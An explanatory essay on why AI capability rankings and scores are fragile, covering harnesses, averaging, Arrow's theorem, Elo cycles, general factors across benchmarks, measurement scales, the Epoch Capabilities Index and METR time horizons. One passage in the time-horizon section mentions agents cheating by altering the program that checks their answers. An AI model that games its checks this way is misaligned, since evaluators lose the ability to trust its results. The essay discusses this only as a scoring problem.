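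ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because a harness built by people who know the games may contain part of the solution, and its score then partly measures their work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had developed while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

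Even a simple instruction can reverse the ranking of two models. Agentick scores agents on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a strong reference program gets 1. The language model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when prompted to name a move at once and 0.228 when prompted to reason briefly first. A model with a fifth as many parameters scored 0.094 with the reasoning prompt, which is higher than the larger model's score without it.

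Cost can also reverse a ranking. Astra uses fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, but the run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt and $5 more for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game and at least two completed it, so the human attempts cost at most about $180 a game, even if all ten people finished.

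### Averages

The ranking of two agents can reverse even when everyone agrees on the tasks, the budget and the harness. Suppose computer A needs 1 second for one task and 1,000 for another, while B needs 10 and 100. A tester might divide each time by a reference machine's time and average the results, so that the long task doesn't dominate the short one.

| Lower is better | A | B |
|---|---|---|
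| Average time relative to A | 1 | 5.05 |
| Average time relative to B | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds |

Whichever computer is the reference looks about five times faster than the other. In "How Not to Lie with Statistics" (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned against averaging normalised results in this way. They recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Changing the reference computer multiplies every computer's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

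A consistent order may still not be the one the user needs. No user in this example waits 31.6 seconds. A user who runs each task once waits for the total, and B is nine times faster. If the user runs the short task 100 times for every run of the long one, both computers take 1,100 seconds, and if the short task is run more often than that, A is faster. The right average therefore depends on how often the user runs each task.

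ARC-AGI-3 scores each level separately because totals would let the longest levels dominate. In one of its games, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five. The benchmark also squares each level's ratio of human actions to agent actions, and this can change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent matches the human figure on one level and needs four times as many actions on another, while a second agent needs 1.5 times as many on both. With equal weights and no squaring, the second agent leads by 67% to 62.5%. With squaring, the first agent leads by 53% to 44%. ARC Prize squares the ratios to penalise very inefficient play heavily, which is a value judgement.

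### Benchmarks as voters

A tester could avoid units altogether by using only the order of the agents on each benchmark, or standard test. The benchmarks then act as voters, as environments do in Alexander's method, and the agents as candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of this kind can have all the properties people would want. Suppose that there are at least three agents, and that the rule must turn any set of benchmark rankings into one consistent overall ranking. It should also meet two conditions:

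- If X is above Y on every benchmark, X is above Y overall.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, so adding or removing a third agent cannot affect it.

The only rules that meet both conditions copy the ranking of a single benchmark and ignore the rest whenever they disagree with it.

Most rules in use violate the second condition. Under one common rule, on each benchmark an agent gets one point for every rival it beats. Suppose X beats Y on three of five benchmarks and so leads 3 points to 2. Then a third agent, Z, joins. The order is X, Y, Z on the three benchmarks where X beats Y, and it is Y, Z, X on the other two. Now Y has 7 points, X has 6 and Z has 2. Adding a weaker agent has put Y ahead of X, although X still beats Y on three of the five benchmarks.

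Averaging the actual scores avoids the theorem, since a third agent doesn't affect anyone else's average. But this works only if a point on one benchmark is worth the same as a point on another, which brings back the problem of units. It also fails if the tester rescales each benchmark so that the best agent gets 100 and the worst gets 0, because a new agent can then change the scale.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were better, the more easily its overall ranking changed for reasons that should not matter, such as the addition of irrelevant models. If the tasks all agree, the ranking is stable but most of the tasks are redundant. Overall rankings are therefore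 least trustworthy on the benchmarks that cover the widest range of abilities.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Majority voting over the maze, cards and chess produced a cycle, but a single game can also contain one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first. No three ratings can put rock above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock. If the three play equally often, their Elo ratings come out equal, so the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the same player wins every time.

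The ranking of two agents can depend on who else enters the tournament. In a tournament with one rock player, three scissors players and one paper player, where a draw counts as half a point, rock comes first with 3 points out of 4. With one rock, one scissors and three papers, rock comes last with 1 point.

David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) how to separate the two parts of such results. They start from the logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j, and write it as

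(r_i − r_j) + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

The first bracket is an ordinary difference in ratings. The second uses two more numbers for each player and can represent a cycle. The formula was tried on games between Go programs, including Zen and two reduced versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using only the network that evaluates positions and the other only the network that proposes moves.

| Pairing | Wins for the first program | Elo prediction | Prediction with the extra numbers |
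|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating version against proposing version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Proposing version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against evaluating version | 60% | 42% | 54% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. A rating system that gives each player more numbers will always fit past results at least as well, so the closer fit is less impressive than the fact that ordinary ratings cannot represent these results.

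Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a way to stop extra entrants from distorting a ranking. They imagine two people who each choose a program to play for them, and find the mixture of choices that neither could improve on. Each program's rating is its average result against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors the mixture is one third of each, and copies of the scissors player share the scissors third, so entering more of them doesn't change the ratings.

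In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues ranked many strategies by strength in games including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, small versions of Go and the computer game StarCraft II, then looked for cycles among strategies of similar strength. They found few cycles among the weakest and strongest strategies and many in between, which gives the shape of a spinning top. Players of middling skill have many different weaknesses, so each can exploit some rivals but not others, while players near perfection have few weaknesses left to exploit. If this holds generally, a single rating works best for experts and worst for the large group of players in the middle.

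A player can be better than any human and still be far from perfect play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best people. The new program did not play Go well, but it tricked KataGo into disastrous mistakes and won more than 97% of their games, even with KataGo set to play at superhuman strength. Yet human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo, beat the new program easily. KataGo's rating predicts its results against ordinary opponents very well, but it did not predict these losses.

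## Do AI systems' abilities rise together enough for a single score?

If agents that did well on one task usually did well on the rest, changing the weights given to the tasks would seldom reverse a ranking, and a single number could summarise many tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others.

Psychologists call a set of tests a *positive manifold* if every pair of them correlates positively. The *general factor* is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of all variation.

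### A general factor from three tests

Suppose many models take tests in maths, coding and reading. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a straight line predicts one score exactly from the other, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight line is no use for predicting it.

| | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

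First, rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. *Principal component analysis* then looks for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. All the correlations here are equal, so each test gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of that sum is

(3 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

This first dimension therefore accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the total, and the other two account for 10% each. The first dimension's share depends partly on the number of tests, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that number. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%, and twelve tests that correlate at 0.7 would give 72.5%, compared with 80% for three tests with the same correlation.

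### The evidence from language models

The early studies produced conflicting results. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor.

Most later work has also found one dominant dimension. Examples include Krakauer's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026); Zeng and Papailiopoulos's *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which uses a much larger collection of scores; and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

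| Source | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, four subsets | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

These shares are not directly comparable, because the analyses used different methods and numbers of tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used subsets in which every model had taken every test, while Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models. But all five analyses found that models with high scores on some tests tend to have high scores on the others. When the missing scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's full collection of 84 models and 133 benchmarks are filled in statistically, every benchmark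 has a positive weight in the first dimension.

The factor seems to be stronger in models than in people, partly because of the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that a model can answer far more questions than a person can be expected to. This makes the models' scores less noisy, which strengthens the correlations between tests. They also suspect that their benchmarks were too similar to one another. For that reason they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", a term they think should require evidence from spatial as well as verbal tests.

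In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that even its overall scores contain substantial measurement noise.

### How the choice of models and tests shapes the factor

In a school with pupils aged from 5 to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older pupils have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Release date has the same effect on language models' test scores. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate across that range even if nothing else connects them.

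Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs on the same subject and 0.68 for pairs on different subjects. It warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations.

Krakauer removed the effect of time by subtracting from each score what a straight-line trend would predict for the model's release date. The first dimension's share on the five tests fell from 90% to 77%. So models that do unusually well for their release date on one test also tend to do so on the others, and progress over time explains only part of the first dimension.

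He also analysed each period separately, using four tests:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened as developers began to build models specialised for reasoning, though he cautions that four models are too few to confirm it. A sample that small can show very little, because even if the four models' scores on four tests were purely random, the first dimension would still account for roughly 60% of the variation on average.

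Factor analysis can also miss an ability that everyone tested has. Almost every current language model writes grammatical English, so grammar hardly varies between them and would not show up as a factor. Yet a model without it would fail most tests. The ADeLe Team, which is developing an alternative to factor analysis, gives this as a reason to distrust factors found in AI systems. The abilities that vary among people have stayed much the same for decades, but those that vary among models change with each generation. Factor analysis also misses abilities that nearly every model lacks, because those hardly vary either.

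Analysts can describe the dimensions of the same scores in different ways. They could report a model's results in maths and coding as two abilities, or as an average and a difference, without losing any information. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, kept three factors and then rotated them, which means choosing new axes so that each question depends mainly on one factor. One resulting factor rests mostly on two tests of common sense, and another on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. This kind of rotation tends to break up a general factor even when the data contain one, which helps to explain how studies of the same public leaderboard can report one factor or three.

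We can't infer a general factor in models from the one in people. Someone who does well on an IQ test will probably do well on many other mental tasks, because those abilities correlate in humans. A language model's high IQ score supports the same inference only if the abilities also correlate in language models.

### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together. Both worlds would produce much the same correlations between scores.

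Epoch AI's second dimension is slightly better evidence for the contingent world. It gives positive weights to tests of using a computer or doing an office job, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on carrying out long tasks, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. But this dimension was only just distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

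Krakauer looked for separate abilities by removing the general factor from the scores on five tests and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even without specialisation. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to almost zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others.

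Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53), so each pair has something in common besides the general factor.

Comparing models built in different ways can help to show whether a single ability lies behind all their scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning, learning new concepts and understanding other people's minds. If a single ability lay behind all the scores, greater size and reasoning training should both have raised them in much the same proportions.

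### The case against one number

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a line that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that nobody can list and weight all those goals without making arbitrary choices, so a system's score on one reasonable scale will be very different from its score on another that is about as plausible.

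They also object to using people as the standard. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would die at once in most of the universe. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, that occasionally makes mistakes few people would make. So a ridiculous mistake is not enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent result on one kind of test does not show broad abilities.

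The choice of weights matters less when scores on different tests are correlated, at least for agents that resemble one another. Suppose one examiner gives maths 80% of the marks and coding and reading 10% each, while another gives reading 80% and the other two 10% each. If scores on the three tests are uncorrelated, the examiners' totals correlate at only 0.26. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, the totals correlate at 0.84. The weights are still arbitrary, but the examiners will agree about most models. They may disagree about models that are close together or have unusual strengths.

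A more public dispute began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

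LeCun answered that brains can follow only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible rules for sorting signals from the eye into "yes" and "no". If each of the million fibres in the optic nerve is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting them. He estimated that a few quadrillion bits are enough to describe a brain, whereas specifying an arbitrary rule would take 2^1,000,000 bits.

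The calculation is right, but almost all of those rules are noise, like almost all the ways of filling boxes in the no-free-lunch theorem, and no animal would benefit from learning them. Hassabis's argument has the same weakness as the example of the ant with galaxies of notebooks, because it describes what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, not how well it performs. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. Neither argument shows whether the abilities people care about rise together in existing systems.

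A score can also be useful without measuring any single thing. A share index summarises the prices of many companies and can help to predict pension values, although no one thinks the index causes the prices to move. Krakauer similarly distinguishes a general factor as a statistical summary from a general factor as a cause inside the mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objections apply mainly to the idea of a general factor as a cause.

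### Profiles of abilities

Another response is to report several numbers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten areas, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for maths and none for storing long-term memories. The total doesn't show this gap, which matters to anyone who wants an assistant to learn on the job.

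Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, and do not combine them. They wrote a guide for each scale describing what a question at each level demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more of any other ability than of the one being measured. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Testing more models wouldn't change it either, whereas a general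 factor has to be recalculated for each new set of models.

A profile of a system's abilities can explain a failure as well as predict it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' illustrations, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third scale won't make up for that. An average of the four abilities would hide this weakness.

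The ADeLe Team, which includes the developers of these scales, reports how well the scales predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. A program learned from each model's past results which demands that model could meet, then estimated its chance of answering new questions correctly. The accuracy measure is the probability that a question the model got right had received a higher estimate than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On kinds of task the program had never seen, it scored 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for the smallest Llama model. Using a model's average score as the estimate would give 0.5, because every question would get the same estimate.

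These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and people still have to decide which abilities the scales include. The scales also leave many comparisons undecided, since one model will seldom match or beat another on all 18.

### What one score predicts, and where it fails

A model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others well enough to reduce the testing needed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no measurable difference to the estimates, as one would expect if a broad ability matters more than the subject. Removing benchmarks that correlated very closely with the hidden one did make the estimates worse.

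Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method starts with each model's average and each benchmark's average, then adds two dimensions to capture strengths and weaknesses. When they varied the number of dimensions in a simpler method, two dimensions predicted hidden scores best, so a single general dimension leaves out some useful information.

In a stricter test, they predicted 27 models using only results from models released earlier, plus a few scores from the new model itself.

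| Known scores for the new model | Typical error on its scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points |

Part of this improvement is an artefact, because the known scores are included in the median as errors of zero. If 10 of a model's 25 scores are known, the median error is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

Predicted scores also separate distant models better than close ones. They put 92% of pairs in the right order when the true gap on a benchmark was at least five points, but 84% when pairs with smaller gaps were included. People comparing the leading models usually care about the small gaps. Predictions were also worse for weaker models, for models unlike any in the collection, and for benchmarks with few results or widely spread scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not include tests of robots or speech, so their results do not show whether one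 score would predict performance in those areas.

A single score fails most clearly when it is used to compare people with models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, gives each model one number. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) tried to place humans on the same scale. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so a single number cannot rank them against people correctly on both tests.

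The Lab therefore used four dimensions, which predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than one did. By late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had roughly caught up with skilled non-specialists on long tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

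The last of these results is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the Lab had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

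## What would it mean for one agent to be twice as capable as another?

Scores that rise together can rank most models sensibly, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its coding agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The same improvement doubled their success rate, cut their failure rate by only 30% (from 77% to 54%), and nearly tripled their odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure (from 0.30 to 0.85).

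### Order, gaps and multiples

Anyone can sort three bowls of water from cold to hot by dipping a hand in each. An *ordinal scale* records only this order, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 5 and 100. Celsius is an *interval scale*, on which equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

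Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. "Twice as hot" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, and zero on the Celsius scale is just the point at which water freezes. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, which makes it a *ratio scale*. The two water temperatures are 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter. Something twice as hot as 10°C is at 293°C.

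| Scale | Example | What can change without losing information | A claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Bowls sorted by touch | Any renumbering that keeps the order | "This bowl is hotter" |
| Interval | Celsius | The zero and the size of the unit | "It warmed twice as much today as yesterday" |
| Ratio | Kelvin | The size of the unit | "This is twice as hot" |

Ratios of temperature also have physical consequences. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂, both in kelvins, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. If T₁ is twice T₂, the limit is one half, whatever the engine is made of. We have no comparable law for what follows when one agent is twice as capable as another.

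Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of the usual measures of AI capability provides a scale on which one agent can be called twice as capable as another. Such a measure has to track some quantity exactly, and that quantity has to be what people care about. Both conditions hold well enough for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, running speed still has a good unit, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at the game.

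As in football, a score of zero on most benchmarks is a true zero for the number of correct answers, but it seldom means that a model has no ability. Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, adds that the choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath had 300 difficult maths problems when Vaintrob wrote, so a model that gained 20 percentage points had solved 60 more. It might have become much better at maths, or it might have learned one technique that 60 similar problems required.

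Some definitions of intelligence provide no way, even in principle, to measure how far apart two agents are. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) counts agent A as at least as intelligent as agent B if A can imitate B so well that B can't reliably tell the imitation from another copy of itself. A is strictly more intelligent if, also, B can't imitate A equally well. Some pairs of agents may have no ranking at all, since each could detect the other's imitation. Mitropolsky has proved that the ranking is transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C) only for a special class of agents and a modified test.

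### Strength at games

Games offer the best case for a real multiple. In the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, every player has a strength s, and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player of strength 2 beats a player of strength 1 in two games out of three, so the odds are 2 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles the player's odds of beating each opponent. A player of strength zero would lose to everyone, so the scale has a true zero.

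Elo ratings are logarithms of these strengths. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2) to the rating. A player rated 2800 is therefore about 3,160 times as strong as one rated 1400, not twice as strong. Sindarov's lead of 72 points over Gukesh makes him 1.5 times as strong, if a draw counts as half a win.

Multiples and gaps can give very different impressions of the same players. A beginner might be rated 800, a club player 1600 and a champion 2800. In Elo points, the champion's lead over the club player is one and a half times the club player's lead over the beginner. But the champion is 1,000 times as strong as the club player, who is 100 times as strong as the beginner, so comparing the multiples makes the upper gap look ten times as large as the lower one. Elo points are the better unit for gaps because successive gains add up. A player who gains 50 points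 from solving puzzles and another 50 from studying openings has made the same improvement twice and gained 100 points in total.

These multiples also depend on the contest, even when the players stay the same. If A is twice as strong as B in single games, A wins a best-of-three match with probability 20/27. The odds are then 20 to 7, which makes A 2.9 times as strong at matches.

A more serious difficulty is that, for tasks without an opponent, the ratio of two agents' Bradley-Terry strengths depends on how finely the comparison distinguishes them as well as on how good they are. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, so her strength at winning jobs will be many times Bob's. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random,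 and the two will look equal. Similarly, a program that always finishes a calculation one second before its rival wins every race, which makes its strength infinitely greater even though it is not infinitely better at arithmetic.

Even in chess, winning is an imperfect measure of ability. The best chess programs draw against each other so often that organisers start their games from positions where one side already has an advantage. Lewis asks whether such a tournament reveals more of the programs' skill at chess or measures something else, since neither program would have allowed the position to arise. The choice of starting positions also affects the gaps between their ratings.

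### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In the Rasch model, a task takes the opponent's place. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with one more term, α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI starts from the scores and works out which values of C, D and α fit them best.

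On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% is one unit below that, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. These distances come from the logistic curve, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would give different ones. The slope of the line in the table is set so that the step from 27% to 50% is one unit.

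| Score | Capability minus difficulty, logistic curve | Capability minus difficulty, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | +2 | +1.7 |
| 98% | +3.9 | +2.1 |

Going from 88% to 98% is almost as large an improvement as going from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, but only about a quarter as large on the straight line. Lewis reports that the two curves fit the data about equally well when the index's developers tried both, with one accounting for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other for 86.8%. He considers the choice of curve a minor problem for the overall trend, but it can change the gap between two particular models.

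The index has no true zero. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, and so does halving them all and doubling every α. Epoch AI can therefore choose any zero and any unit, and it has changed both. GPT-5 had an index of 2.7 on an early version and 150 on a later one. Nobody can conclude from these numbers that GPT-5 is a given number of times as capable as another model.

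Whether the gaps are real is harder to settle. Higher scores can come from better models or from benchmarks that separate models more sharply. The calculation distinguishes the two by assuming that every benchmark has a logistic curve, though its steepness can vary. Lewis doubts this assumption and argues that without it, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them.

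A perfect test wouldn't help either, because if every model above a certain capability scored 100% and every model below it scored 0%, the results would show which models were better but not by how much. The psychologist Joel Michell finds it suspicious that psychological measurements have equally spaced scales only because people perform inconsistently, and lose them when the test becomes perfect. Lewis is less sure that this is a fault, because a success rate of 70% gives more information than a pass or a fail.

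The index appears to rise faster from 2024, and Lewis suggests that a change in the tests may explain at least part of this. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive", because a real acceleration would also fit it.

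According to Lewis, Epoch AI defends its scale by arguing that equal gaps in the index reflect equal gaps in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, though other things people care about may not rise in step with it. Epoch AI also looked for the 2024 acceleration in three other measures. It found one in a group of maths benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis replies that the two measures that sped up also contain sharper tests at their harder end, so they may share the index's distortion.

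According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied the company's internal data and found that scores on its version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. This follows only if a point gained recently represents as much progress as a point gained earlier. If each recent point represented about half as much progress as an earlier one, there would be no acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

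### Hours of human work

METR's own scale has a true zero, because it measures tasks by how long people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it expects success four times in five. METR fits the curve

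P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and α is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to h/(h + t), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the task as the opponent. An agent with a horizon of one hour then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Doubling its horizon doubles its odds of success on every task.

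Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for a series of leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and few remained that could show its limits. The estimate for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was just under five hours, so the horizon may have grown more than tenfold or hardly at all. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

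Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the collection. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A long horizon on software tasks therefore does not imply a long one on tasks that need judgement.

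The value also depends on how METR scores cheating, such as altering the program that checks the answer. An agent might honestly complete 40% of eight-hour tasks, cheat on 20% and fail the other 40%. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counted as failure, 60% if it counted as success and 50% if METR left those attempts out. Its 50% horizon would be shorter than eight hours in the first case, longer in the second and exactly eight hours in the third.

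When one curve is fitted to all the tasks, a model's 50% horizon, the usual headline figure, can fall even though the model has done better. Lewis found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon would have been about 25% shorter. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so without them it is steeper and falls to 50% sooner. The 80% horizon rises, as one would expect.

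### Does a horizon twice as long mean twice the capability?

METR's more precise estimates are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions of one model was larger than all previous progress in AI.

| Measure of the step | From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes added | About 292 | 426 |
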